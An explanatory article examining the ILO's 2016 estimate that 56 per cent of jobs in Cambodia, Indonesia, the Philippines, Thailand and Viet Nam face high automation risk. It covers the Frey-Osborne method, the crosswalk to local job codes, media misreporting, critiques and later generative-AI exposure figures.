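# The ILO's 2016 estimate that 56 per cent of jobs in five Southeast Asian countries face a high risk of automation

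## What did the ILO study claim, and how was the 56 per cent calculated?

In July 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, published an estimate that 56 per cent of all jobs in five Southeast Asian countries were at high risk of automation "over the next decade or two", or by about 2036. The countries were Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. All five belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members. The study's name for them was the ASEAN-5, a label that other writers use for other sets of countries.

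The 56 per cent estimate comes from *ASEAN in transformation: the future of jobs at risk of automation* (2016), a 35-page paper by Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh of the ILO. It was Working Paper No 9 of the Bureau for Employers' Activities, the office through which the ILO deals with employers' organisations, and part of a series on technology in ASEAN. The ILO announced the figure in its press release for a better-publicised study in the same series, which covered five industries. For that study, the ILO surveyed more than 4,000 enterprises and 2,700 students and interviewed over 330 people, according to UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce*. Chang and Huynh calculated the 56 per cent separately, without using those surveys or interviews.

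The share of jobs at high risk was 70 per cent in Viet Nam, 57 in Cambodia, 56 in Indonesia, 49 in the Philippines and 44 in Thailand. The study leaves out Malaysia and Singapore because the ILO had no access to the national data it needed, according to *Millions of Asean jobs at risk from automation* (Cher, 2016).

Each occupation has an automation probability between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that computer-controlled equipment could do the work. An occupation is at high risk if its probability is above 0.7, at medium risk between 0.3 and 0.7, and at low risk below 0.3. Chang and Huynh took these probabilities from a study of the United States by two researchers in Oxford three years earlier, so the meaning of the 56 per cent depends largely on how those researchers estimated them.

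### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

The researchers were the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael (now Maike) Osborne. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) set out to rank American occupations by their susceptibility to what they called computerisation. The ILO worked from a version that had not yet been published in a journal. The journal version, *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2016), went online on 29 September 2016, almost three months after the ILO's announcement.

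Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the skills and abilities it requires on standard scales. The 2010 edition covered 903 occupations. They merged the most narrowly defined occupations to fit the official US job codes and dropped the titles for which O\*NET had no data, leaving 702 occupations. These accounted for 138.44 million jobs, about 97 per cent of US employment.

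Then they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. With a group of machine learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read each occupation's O\*NET description and gave it a 1 if they thought it automatable and a 0 if they did not. They asked whether the tasks of the job could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them, and gave a 1 only if they believed that machines could take over every task. Dishwashers, taxi drivers, accountants and sewing machine operators got a 1, while plumbers, judges, economists and waiters got a 0.

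For the other 632 occupations they needed something they could measure. They reasoned that three kinds of work would stay hard for machines over the next decade or two, and they called these engineering bottlenecks. One was perceiving and handling irregular objects in untidy surroundings, another was creative work, and the last was work that depends on dealing with people. Nine O\*NET variables stood in for the three:

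- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in a cramped space or an awkward position;
- for creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Nearly all of these are ratings of the level of ability a job requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, quickly packing oranges into crates a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high level. After this step, each occupation is represented by nine numbers, and 70 of the occupations also have a label of 0 or 1.

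A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method for estimating the probability that a case belongs to a class, extended the labels to the rest. Behind each yes-or-no label the method supposes a continuous score f, which Frey and Osborne gloss as "automatability", and a logistic curve turns the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 2.1 gives 0.89. Ordinary logistic regression would require f to rise or fall in a straight line with each rating. The Gaussian process assumes much less, roughly that occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores, and a covariance function K measures the similarity. In the basic form of the model, the expected score of an occupation with ratings x\* is

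m = K(x\*, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X holds the ratings of the 70 labelled occupations and y their labels. The score is thus a weighted sum of 70 human verdicts, with the weights depending on how closely the new occupation resembles each of the labelled ones. (Yes-or-no labels make the exact calculation intractable, so Frey and Osborne used a standard approximation, expectation propagation.) An occupation that resembles none of the 70 falls back towards 0.5, the model's equivalent of a shrug.

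To check the method, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. The version they adopted scored 0.894, against 0.827 for the linear model. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with their own labels. Nobody had a record of which occupations machines had actually taken over.

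Finally, they ran the classifier over all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled. They treated their labels as noisy measurements of an unknown truth, so the classifier's estimate for an occupation could contradict its label. For example, waiters, whom they had labelled 0, came out at 0.94, and surveyors, labelled 1, came out at 0.38.

With cut-offs at 0.7 and 0.3, 47 per cent of US employment in 2010 fell into the high-risk class, 19 per cent into the medium and 33 per cent into the low. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations above 0.7, so it includes all carpenters (0.72) but no maids or housekeeping cleaners (0.69).

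### From American occupations to five labour forces

Chang and Huynh wanted the same head count for the ASEAN-5. They took the number of workers from each country's labour force survey, a household survey in which the statistical office asks people whether they work, what work they do, and on what terms. Indonesia had the largest workforce of the five, and its survey dated from 2010, six years before publication.

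The surveys do not use American job codes, so Chang and Huynh used an occupational crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one classification to those of another. They first matched the US codes to the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), the ILO's list of job types, and then matched the ISCO codes to those that each country's statisticians use. They matched 31 occupations by hand.

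The US and ISCO classifications divide occupations differently, so several US occupations often correspond to one ISCO code. In those cases Chang and Huynh gave the code the simple average of the US probabilities, without weighting it by how many people do each job. For example, ISCO has a single group for bus and tram drivers, while Frey and Osborne's US list separates transit and intercity bus drivers, at 0.67, from school bus drivers, at 0.89. Averaging just those two gives 0.78, which puts the combined group at high risk even in a country with hardly any school buses, where nearly all the drivers do the job rated 0.67.

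Once every national code had a probability, the rest was addition. For each country Chang and Huynh took the number of people whom the survey put in each occupation, added up the occupations above 70 per cent, and divided by total employment:

high-risk share = jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7 ÷ all jobs

Cambodia's sewing machine operators illustrate the method. In Oxford, some time before September 2013, Frey, Osborne and their colleagues read the O\*NET description of the American sewing machine operator and labelled the occupation 1. The classifier, trained on that label and 69 others, gave it a probability of 0.89. The crosswalk assigned the same probability to the matching Cambodian code. Cambodia's survey counted about 447,000 people under that code, and since 89 per cent is above the cut-off, all of them went into the high-risk total. The method counts every worker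 in an occupation above the cut-off, whether its probability is 71 per cent or 99. Multiplying the workers by the probability would have given about 398,000. The number of operators was the only Cambodian information in the calculation, and their wages, their machines and the kind of garments they sew did not affect the 89 per cent.

Adding up the five countries in this way gives 137.1 million high-risk jobs out of 244.2 million, or 56.1 per cent. This method gives more weight to countries with more workers, but a simple average of the five national shares would be similar, at 55.2 per cent.

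### Which workers the 137 million are

The 244.2 million jobs are of all kinds, although most newspaper readers in July 2016 were told otherwise. They include the jobs of wage and salary employees, own-account workers (self-employed people without regular employees, such as smallholders or market sellers), and people who work unpaid on family farms or in family shops.

*Millions of South East Asian jobs may be lost to robots* (Aravindan, 2016), a Reuters report, gave the figure as "about 137 million workers or 56 percent of the salaried workforce". Papers far from the region ran the same story, including the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, under the title *Millions of SE Asian jobs may be lost to automation* (2016). The word "salaried" is wrong, because 137 million is 56 per cent of everyone who worked in the five countries, some 245 million people. Only roughly 103 million of them were wage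 employees.

The slip is hard to spot because the high-risk share among wage employees also happens to be about 56 per cent. But 56 per cent of the 103 million wage employees is about 58 million people. The remaining 79 million or so high-risk jobs belonged to people who were not wage employees, so no employer could dismiss them and replace them with a machine.

The confusion over salaried employment probably began inside the ILO. UN News used the phrase "56 per cent of all salaried employment" when summarising the ILO's press release, and Sanders (2016), in *Robots threaten millions of jobs in Asia* for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, quoted the same words from an ILO statement. One of the charts in Chang and Huynh's own paper also carries the wrong label. Others at the ILO described the figure differently. Gary Rynhart, who presented the findings for the ILO at a briefing that month,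 spoke of 56 to 57 per cent of "all jobs", as Cher reported. A slide deck from the wider project, the ILO's *ASEAN in transformation*, lists the five country figures under the word "workers" and does not mention salaries.

The story lost more of its qualifications as it spread. IBTimes UK's *Millions of south-east Asian jobs could be taken over by robots* reported that more than half of the "people" in the five countries could lose their jobs. Saigoneer's *Over Half of Southeast Asian Workers Could Lose Jobs in 20 Years* gave the share as 65 per cent, presumably through swapped digits, and said the workers "could be made redundant". By September a business briefing, *South-east Asia automation could see labour unrest* (2016), attributed the risk to the 137 million workers to automation in manufacturing and services, although the figure covers the whole economy. Sanders was one of the few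 to include a sceptic, Tim Forsyth, a professor of development at the London School of Economics. Forsyth questioned whether the effects would be so severe and pointed out that people in Europe and North America had moved out of factory work since the 1960s while service industries grew.

The larger change in these retellings was from "at high risk of automation" to "could lose their jobs". Chang and Huynh had warned against that reading. The 56 per cent concerns technical feasibility, meaning whether a machine could do the work at all, and not whether an employer would save money by buying one. They wrote that it does not predict how many jobs will disappear or when. Even the press release that called the jobs salaried said that mass displacement was "not imminent". The ILO now uses more cautious language when it writes about a different technology, generative AI. Its 2026 release, *AI may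 affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region*, reports that 22.9 per cent of employment across ASEAN has more than minimal "exposure" to generative AI, and that 3.3 per cent is in the highest category.

Both of Chang and Huynh's warnings go back to the Oxford study. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would also depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance, none of which they modelled. They also attached no date to their probabilities, noting that one can judge whether an occupation really is automatable only once automation has happened, "at some indeterminate point in the future". The "decade or two" in the ILO's headline comes from their looser statement that the high-risk jobs are potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

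## Which jobs and workers make up the 56 per cent?

Restaurants, shops and building sites have higher shares of high-risk jobs than factories do, although the news coverage focused on factories and robots. Chang and Huynh broke down the five countries' jobs by industry as well as by occupation. The table gives their figures for the share of jobs at high risk in seven industries. Beside each is an American occupation found in that industry and the automation probability Frey and Osborne gave it.

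| Industry | Jobs at high risk, five countries together (%) | An American occupation and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 80.7 | Waiters, 0.94 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 77.5 | Retail salespersons, 0.92 |
| Construction | 70.8 | Construction labourers, 0.88 |
| Manufacturing | 61.6 | Sewing machine operators, 0.89 |
| Agriculture | 56.6 | Agricultural workers, 0.87; farmers and ranchers, 0.047 |
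| Health and social work | 18.7 | Registered nurses, 0.009 |
| Education | 8.7 | Elementary school teachers, 0.004 |

An industry's share depends only on its mix of occupations. Schools employ mostly teachers, who score close to zero on the American list, and the 8.7 per cent are presumably their clerks, cooks and drivers. Restaurants employ waiters, cooks and counter staff, nearly all of whom score above the cut-off. The restaurant industry therefore ranked above manufacturing, even though it had hardly any robots and car plants had used them for decades.

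Most of the 137 million workers in high-risk jobs live in Indonesia and Viet Nam. Indonesia had about 108 million people in work in 2010, and 56 per cent of them, some 60 million, were in high-risk jobs. Viet Nam had about half as many workers, but 70 per cent of them were in such jobs, which adds roughly 37 million. Cambodia's garment workers got much of the attention, but the country's labour force is too small to affect the total much.

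### Farmers and street sellers

About 55 million of the 137 million high-risk jobs are in agriculture, and street and market sellers hold nearly 23 million more. Together, these two groups account for about 78 million jobs, or 57 per cent of the high-risk total.

It would be natural to conclude that farming pushed the percentage up, but it didn't. If 55 million jobs are 56.6 per cent of agriculture, then agriculture employed about 97 million people, two-fifths of everyone at work in the five countries. Its high-risk share is almost the same as the average for all jobs, so taking agriculture out leaves the result where it was:

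(137 − 55) ÷ (244 − 97) ≈ 56 per cent

Farming therefore accounts for many of the people in high-risk jobs, but including it barely changes the percentage. Including the sellers does raise it. If both groups are excluded, about 59 million of the remaining 124 million jobs are at high risk, or 48 per cent.

The share for agriculture is sensitive to how farmers are classified, because the American list separates farm managers from farm workers, a split that suits American farms. "Farmers, ranchers, and other agricultural managers" have a probability of 0.047, among the lowest of all, while hired hands, listed under "miscellaneous agricultural workers", have 0.87. A smallholder in Java or the Mekong Delta does both jobs, deciding what to plant and then planting it. The probability assigned to that smallholder depends on the code that the national statisticians chose and the American title that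 the crosswalk matched to it.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the 97 million people in agriculture are classed as farmers or labourers. The headline figure would have been about 34 per cent if all of them had been given the farmer's automation probability of 0.047, and about 73 per cent if all had been given the labourer's 0.87. Neither extreme is sensible, but such a wide range from one decision about job titles is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The same decision may explain part of the gap between Viet Nam's 70 per cent and Thailand's 44 per cent, since both countries have many smallholders.

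The closest American category to street and market sellers, which also covers newspaper sellers and door-to-door salespeople, has an automation probability of 0.94. Retail salespersons, the other plausible match, are at 0.92. Street and market sellers therefore count as high risk with either match.

The 78 million farm workers and sellers must overlap heavily with the roughly 79 million high-risk workers who had no employer, but the two groups are not identical. Plantation labourers, for example, work in agriculture for a wage, while self-employed taxi drivers neither farm nor sell.

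### Garments, call centres and other paid work

The results that drew the most attention were for wage employees in a few export and service industries. In textiles, clothing and footwear, the share of wage employees in high-risk occupations was 88 per cent in Cambodia, 86 per cent in Viet Nam and 64 per cent in Indonesia. In the Philippine business process outsourcing (BPO) industry, which consists of call centres and back offices, the share was 89 per cent. It was 85 per cent in Indonesian retail and 73 per cent in Thai motor vehicle manufacturing. The ILO put Cambodia's garment figure on its slides directly after the national shares, and Aravindan reported the three garment figures as the shares of workers "at high risk of losing their jobs".

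These industries account for only a small share of the 137 million workers at high risk. Aravindan puts the number of people in textiles, clothing and footwear across the whole region at nine million. Even if all nine million had worked in the five countries and been at high risk, they would make up less than 7 per cent of the 137 million. Cambodia's 447,000 sewing machine operators make up about a third of one per cent. The Philippine BPO industry employed little more than a million people at the time. Both industries were important, since Cambodia's exports depended on garments and the Philippines earned much of its foreign currency from BPO, but a reader can learn little from them about who the 137 million are.

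The estimate gives operators in both countries the same American probability of automation, so differences in machinery cannot explain the 24-point gap between the Cambodian and Indonesian garment industries. Either Indonesia's industry employs proportionally fewer people in occupations above the 0.7 cut-off, or its survey sorted workers into broader groups, some of which averaged below the cut-off, and both could well be true.

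Call centres show how much an industry's figure can depend on job titles. The American list gives telemarketers a probability of 0.99, one of the highest, but puts customer service representatives, who answer calls, at 0.55, in the medium class. A crosswalk that merged the two occupations and took the simple average, 0.77, would have put all of these agents in the high-risk group, whereas one that kept them separate would have left out most agents who answer questions about bank accounts. Since 89 per cent of the industry is at high risk, the codes for call-centre agents must mostly have ended up above 0.7.

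### Women, schooling and pay

Chang and Huynh also found that women were more likely than men to work in a high-risk occupation. The likelihood was also higher for workers with less schooling and, among wage employees, for those with low pay. Cher, who reported from the briefing where the ILO presented its findings, noted that many of the industries concerned employ large numbers of women.

These findings reflect who does which job. Women are at higher risk in the estimate because more of them work in occupations above the cut-off. The lower risk for better-educated and better-paid workers was to be expected, since Frey and Osborne had found that American occupations with higher wages and better-educated workers tended to have lower probabilities of automation. Applying the same probabilities to Southeast Asia will produce much the same pattern wherever better-educated and better-paid workers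 hold similar jobs.

The text of the study overstates the difference between women and men. For Viet Nam, Chang and Huynh wrote that women were 2.3 times as likely as men to be in a high-risk job. Their own figures are 79.7 per cent of women's jobs and 61.7 per cent of men's, a ratio of 1.3.

The 2.3 is an odds ratio, the usual output of a logistic regression. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not:

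women: 0.797 ÷ 0.203 = 3.93

men: 0.617 ÷ 0.383 = 1.61

odds ratio: 3.93 ÷ 1.61 = 2.4

The published figure is slightly lower, probably because the regression holds the workers' other characteristics constant. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is rare (2 per cent against 1 per cent gives an odds ratio of 2.02), but much larger when the outcome is as common as high-risk work is in Viet Nam. If women there really were 2.3 times as likely as men to hold a high-risk job, the share among women would be an impossible 142 per cent (2.3 × 61.7).

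A difference of 18 percentage points is substantial, even though the 2.3 exaggerates it. The text describes the other odds ratios, including those for education, as "times as likely" too, which exaggerates the differences wherever high-risk jobs are common. It also appears to swap the results that the appendix table of regression estimates lists for Cambodia and Indonesia.

### What the companion report expected by about 2025

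The 56 per cent estimate doesn't show how machines might arrive in these workplaces. The better-publicised study in the series, *ASEAN in transformation: how technology is changing jobs and enterprises* (2016), does address this. Chang and Huynh wrote it with Gary Rynhart, also of the ILO, as Working Paper No 10. It covers five industries: cars and car parts, electrical and electronic goods, textiles, clothing and footwear, BPO, and retail. For the study, the ILO surveyed firms, conducted interviews and held six national and regional consultation meetings. The report looks ahead to roughly 2025. It hardly covers farmers and street sellers, who make up most of the 137 million.

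The ILO expected electric drive, lighter materials and self-driving features to change which parts the region's car suppliers would make. It also expected robots to take over more of the assembly line, and the industry to need fewer low-skilled assemblers and more engineers and technicians. Thailand, the region's largest car producer, stood to be affected most.

According to the report, robots, 3D printing and the spread of internet-connected devices would change both electronics products and how factories make them. Low-skilled jobs in repetitive assembly were again the most exposed. But a United Nations summary of the report described manufacturers introducing automation step by step, to improve quality, consistency and safety, in "human-centric, collaborative ways" that made skilled workers more productive rather than replacing them.

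The account of robots as helpers seems at odds with the 73 per cent for Thai motor vehicles, which came from the same ILO bureau in the same month. The percentage was calculated from American job descriptions, while the account draws on what firms in the region told the ILO. Firms know what technology they have bought and plan to buy, which the calculation leaves out. They are less reliable about later developments, and managers have reasons to describe a new robot as a colleague. Cher reported that some industries seemed unaware that technology was "creeping up on them".

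In BPO, the report predicted that cloud computing and software that handles routine requests would take over simple calls and data processing. The remaining work, known in the trade as knowledge process outsourcing, would be harder and require specialist knowledge, so the Philippines would need workers with different training. In retail, it predicted that change would come mainly through online and mobile shopping and the analysis of customer data. Shop staff would need digital skills, and shops would have to compete with sellers who had no premises. These changes differ from machines doing the work of sales assistants, which is what the 85 per cent figure for Indonesian retail measures.

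The report's outlook was worst for clothing and footwear. It listed 3D printing, body scanning, computer-aided design and sewing robots ("sewbots") as technologies that could let a factory make a garment to a customer's measurements with few workers. It predicted that sewbots would appear mostly near buyers in Europe, the United States and China, rather than in Southeast Asia. Replacing a seamstress with a machine saves far more money where wages are high, and clothes made near the shops reach them sooner. Aravindan quoted Deborah France-Massin, who directed the ILO's Bureau for Employers' Activities, as saying of countries that compete on cheap labour that "price advantage is no longer enough."

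On this account, Cambodian garment workers could lose their jobs to automation even if no robots entered Cambodia, because buyers could move their orders to Europe or the United States. Chang and Huynh's 88 per cent is a poor guide to how many jobs would be lost this way, because they assessed the risk to each occupation separately. If a factory in Phnom Penh buys sewing robots, the operators' jobs are in danger, but the factory may keep its mechanics and even hire more. If it loses its orders instead, it closes, and the mechanics lose their jobs along with the operators, however low their automation probability.

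## Does the figure measure the risk of losing a job in these countries?

The figure does not measure the risk of losing a job, and Chang and Huynh did not claim that it did. Viet Nam's 70 per cent, for example, is the share of workers in occupations that machines could supposedly take over, not the chance that any one of those workers will lose their job. Critics have also questioned whether the figure measures even technical feasibility, and their first doubts concern the American probabilities it relies on.

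### The 70 labels

Every probability in the ILO's calculation depends on the labels that Frey and Osborne gave 70 occupations by hand. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, complained that outsiders cannot check those labels, because Frey and Osborne gave so little information about who the experts were, how they reached their decisions and how often they disagreed. The economist Alan Blinder had been more open when he scored American occupations by how easily employers could move the work abroad. He explained his ground rules and compared his ranking with three others. It correlated at 0.6 with a ranking by a Harvard Business School team, at 0.38 with one by a human resources professional and at 0.16 with an objective index. Judgements of this kind evidently vary a good deal from person to person, and Frey and Osborne reported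 no similar comparison.

Frey and Osborne tried to limit bias by labelling only the jobs they felt sure about. Lippolis answered that people can be both confident and biased, and that clear-cut cases are poor training for unclear ones. Someone who learned to tell children from adults by looking only at five-year-olds and forty-year-olds would pass a test on people of those ages but struggle with teenagers. The classifier's good score came from the same kind of test, one that used only clear-cut jobs. The score was an average across trials, each with only 35 occupations to learn from, and Frey and Osborne did not publish how much the scores varied.

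Lippolis also found Frey and Osborne unclear about the date. They asked experts what the equipment of 2013 could do, yet presented the results as a guide to the next decade or two. If the experts' labels were right, machines could already do the jobs marked 1 (automatable). A probability of 0.89 would then measure how closely an occupation resembles those jobs, not the chance that it will be automated by 2036.

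Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their "study wasn't even a prediction". They explained that they had estimated how exposed existing jobs were to recent technology and had said nothing about the pace. This clarification removes the support for the ILO's "next decade or two". But readers had reason to see a forecast in the 2013 study, where Frey and Osborne wrote that one could see their probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the high-risk occupations automated relatively soon.

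Osborne and Frey also defended the classifier with the example of waiters, whose jobs the experts had considered safe from automation but the classifier had not. They took the later opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the classifier was right. This is weak evidence, because Eatsa showed that some diners will do without table service, not that a machine can wait at tables.

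Lippolis is less reliable on the ILO study itself. He wrongly listed Malaysia and Singapore among the five countries. Chang and Huynh calculated the 56 per cent by counting workers in high-risk jobs, and used a regression only to describe who holds those jobs. Lippolis wrote that the figure came from the regression, so his objection to including workers' personal characteristics does not apply to it. His other objection, that they carried results from one country to others without much thought for the economic environment, does apply.

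### Why other estimates came out at 9 and 14 per cent

The best-known rival estimates are far lower. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that Frey and Osborne were wrong to treat each occupation as uniform, because two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adults that records what individual workers do in their jobs. From the American responses they estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with tasks and other characteristics, and they applied the result to 21 OECD countries. On average, they found 9 per cent of jobs at high risk. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, using Frey and Osborne's 70 occupation labels and Canadian data, estimated 14 per cent across 32 countries, ranging from 6 per cent in Norway to 33 per cent in Slovakia.

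Osborne and Frey doubted that differences in tasks could explain such a large gap. They pointed out that truck drivers mostly drive trucks, and that firms simplify work to suit a new machine, as farms did for the tractor. They also objected that the 9 per cent study used sex, education and income to predict how automatable a job is. Under that approach, a female taxi driver with a doctorate is less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. Lippolis criticised both studies because the experts had judged occupations as a whole, and the economists then applied those judgements to individual workers whose jobs the experts had never considered.

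The choice of statistical model seems to explain more of the gap than tasks do. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, asked 35 machine learning experts and industry professionals about the 100 most common occupations in Austria, and combined the answers with PIAAC data. A model that treated the answers as yes or no put a much higher share of jobs at risk than one that used the average opinion, a fraction between 0 and 1. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the yes-or-no model left out occupations on which the experts disagreed. Still, it is easy to see how the choice could matter so much when everything depends on a cut-off at 70 per cent. Take two imaginary countries:

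- in one, half the workers have a probability of 0.95 and half 0.05, so the average is 0.5 and the high-risk share is 50 per cent;
- in the other, every worker has a probability of 0.5, so the average is again 0.5 and the high-risk share is zero.

Frey and Osborne's results look like the first country, with most occupations near one end or the other. The OECD's look more like the second. Its median job had a probability of 48 per cent, and 32 per cent of jobs lay between 50 and 70. If the cut-off were 50 instead of 70, the OECD's 14 per cent would become 46. (Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent would rise too, by at most the 19 per cent of jobs in their medium class.)

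The fall in the American figure from 47 per cent to 9 does not justify scaling down the ILO's figure in proportion, from 56 per cent to 11, because part of that fall is an effect of the model and neither study covered the five countries. The criticism about tasks may well be stronger in Southeast Asia than in the OECD, though, because a job title may not mean the same thing there.

### American job titles in Southeast Asia

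Some of the probabilities from Chang and Huynh's crosswalk are plainly wrong for the people concerned. Viet Nam's survey counted 1.6 million "house builders", whose probability of automation is put at 7.1 per cent. That is the value for construction managers in Frey and Osborne's appendix, where construction labourers have 88 per cent. Village heads have 1.5 per cent, the value for chief executives, whose tasks in O\*NET include "conferring with board members". Shopkeepers have 16 per cent, which matches general and operations managers, while people who sell from a stall have 94 per cent.

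These mismatches do not all push the figure the same way. If the house builders had the labourers' probability, Viet Nam's high-risk share would rise by about three points, to 73 per cent. The line between a shop and a stall matters more. Moving the nearly 23 million street and market sellers to the shopkeepers' 16 per cent would take them all out of the high-risk class:

(137 − 23) ÷ 244 ≈ 47 per cent

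A woman who sells noodles and soap from the front room of her house could reasonably go under either heading.

Farming shows the problem best, because it explains most of the difference between the country with the highest share and the country with the lowest. Viet Nam's statisticians file most farm work under labourers, who are at high risk, and Thailand's do not. To see how much this matters, keep everything else in Viet Nam as it is and replace the high-risk share of its farm jobs with Thailand's:

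new share = 70 − a × (v − t)

Here a is agriculture's share of all Vietnamese jobs, and v and t are the percentages of farm jobs at high risk in Viet Nam and Thailand. The result is about 47 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in Thailand. Farm work therefore accounts for 23 of the 26 percentage points separating the two countries. The change would also remove about 12 million people from the high-risk total and lower the five-country figure to about 51 per cent.

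Chang and Huynh interpret the difference as a sign that Thai farming is more sophisticated. It may be, and a skilled commercial farmer does belong under a different code from a hired hand. But the calculation includes no data on tractors, irrigation or farm size, so sophistication could affect it only through the code that a statistician chose. Large, mechanised farms are also usually easier to automate further, so more sophisticated farming is an odd reason for a lower risk.

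### Whether a machine would pay

Even with a perfect crosswalk, the estimate would leave out cost and other influences on how quickly machines spread. Chang and Huynh gave reasons why this might happen slowly in the region: informal businesses have little capital to invest, wages are low, skills are scarce, and customers may want to deal with a person. They cited surveys in which hotel industry leaders saw increasing demand for human service. They also thought that the routine, manual nature of farm work might speed up automation. The calculation included none of these factors, although they matter greatly for the industries at the top of their list, hotels and restaurants followed by retail.

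An employer who wants to save on labour will buy a machine only if

yearly cost of the machine < workers replaced × yearly cost of a worker

Whether it makes financial sense to automate a job depends partly on local wages. A machine that costs $12,000 a year and replaces two workers saves money only where each worker costs more than $6,000 a year, so it could be worth buying in Ohio but not in Phnom Penh. Frey and Osborne wrote that cotton spinning mechanised first in eighteenth-century Britain because wages there were high relative to the price of capital. They also expected wages to rise relative to capital prices in the long run, in which case low wages would delay automation but not prevent it.

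Lack of capital may not protect people from automation either. A market seller will not buy a robot, but can still lose customers to a supermarket or an online shop that has automated its warehouse. The seller would then lose income without being dismissed, and the 94 per cent figure for the seller's occupation does not measure that loss.

The World Bank tried to put a number on the delay. Its *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation, again using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then lowered the figures to allow for slow adoption. The background paper did not explain the step, so Lippolis reconstructed it. Rich countries would take 30 years to automate all the jobs at risk, upper-middle-income countries 11.71 years longer, lower-middle-income countries 18.57 years longer and low-income countries 28. Assuming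 steady progress, the adjusted figure is the share automated after 30 years. For Bolivia, a lower-middle-income country with 61 per cent of jobs at risk, that gives

61 × 30 ÷ (30 + 18.57) ≈ 38 per cent

In July 2016 the World Bank classed Thailand as upper-middle-income and the other four countries as lower-middle-income. The same arithmetic would lower Viet Nam's figure from 70 per cent to 43 per cent, Thailand's from 44 to 32, and the figure for all five countries from 56 to roughly 35.

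The size of this adjustment deserves little trust. Lippolis could find no basis for the 30 years, and with 20 years Bolivia's figure would be 32 per cent. The extra years came from research on how long a technology takes to first reach a country, not how long it then takes to spread through the country's firms. These lags have also shortened. The internet reached even slow-adopting countries within about 11 years.

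A newer approach builds local conditions into the score. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether current technology could take over a substantial part of each of 18,797 work tasks, at an acceptable quality and cost, in each of 124 economies. In low-income economies, 43.2 per cent of the judgements changed from exposed to not exposed when local conditions replaced American ones, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income economies. None of the five countries is in the low-income group, so 43.2 per cent would overstate the correction for them, but it is the clearest evidence that American scores are too high for poorer economies.

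The scores have some support from outside the model because they were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was in 11 of 12 countries. But the tasks still come from O\*NET, an American list that Garg and colleagues acknowledge cannot capture all local variation, especially in informal work. Including prices and power supply in the calculation does not help much if the list omits the tasks a noodle seller actually does.

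### Jobs lost and jobs gained

The 56 per cent is a gross figure. Chang and Huynh counted jobs that existed when the surveys were taken and made no allowance for jobs that new technology might create. Frey and Osborne had also considered only what they called the substitution effect, in which machines take over existing work.

Machines can also raise employment. If they make a product cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and it takes workers to supply what they buy. Osborne and Frey argued that their 47 per cent was not excessive by pointing to American farming, which employed over 40 per cent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. The example supports them on how much work can change, but far more Americans have jobs today than in 1900, so a large gross figure need not mean mass unemployment.

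The gains may not match the losses or go to the same people. Stephany and Lorenz cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. A forecast of the net effect on jobs in the five countries would need assumptions about wages, prices, demand and trade. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey attempted a similar forecast for the whole world and concluded that between 3 and 14 per cent of workers might have to change occupational category by 2030, a wide range that suggests how difficult such forecasts are.

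### A different ranking for generative AI

Since 2025 the ILO has had a newer measure for these countries, an index of exposure to generative AI (technology that produces text, images and computer code). The index estimates how much of an occupation's work the technology could automate or assist with. The table compares Chang and Huynh's shares with those in the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026). The 2026 shares count everyone in an occupation with more than minimal exposure.

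| Country | High risk of automation, 2016 study (%) | Exposed to generative AI, 2026 brief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 70 | 20.8 |
| Cambodia | 57 | about 21 |
| Indonesia | 56 | 21.7 |
| Philippines | 49 | 28.1 |
| Thailand | 44 | 20.6 |

The two columns measure different things, so the lower numbers on the right do not mean that the risk has fallen. The countries' order has changed. The Philippines had the second-lowest share in 2016 and now has the highest, because so many Filipinos work in services, including BPO. Viet Nam, which had by far the highest share in 2016, is now almost level with Thailand. Farm labour and sewing, which greatly raised the older figures, involve little that a text generator can do.

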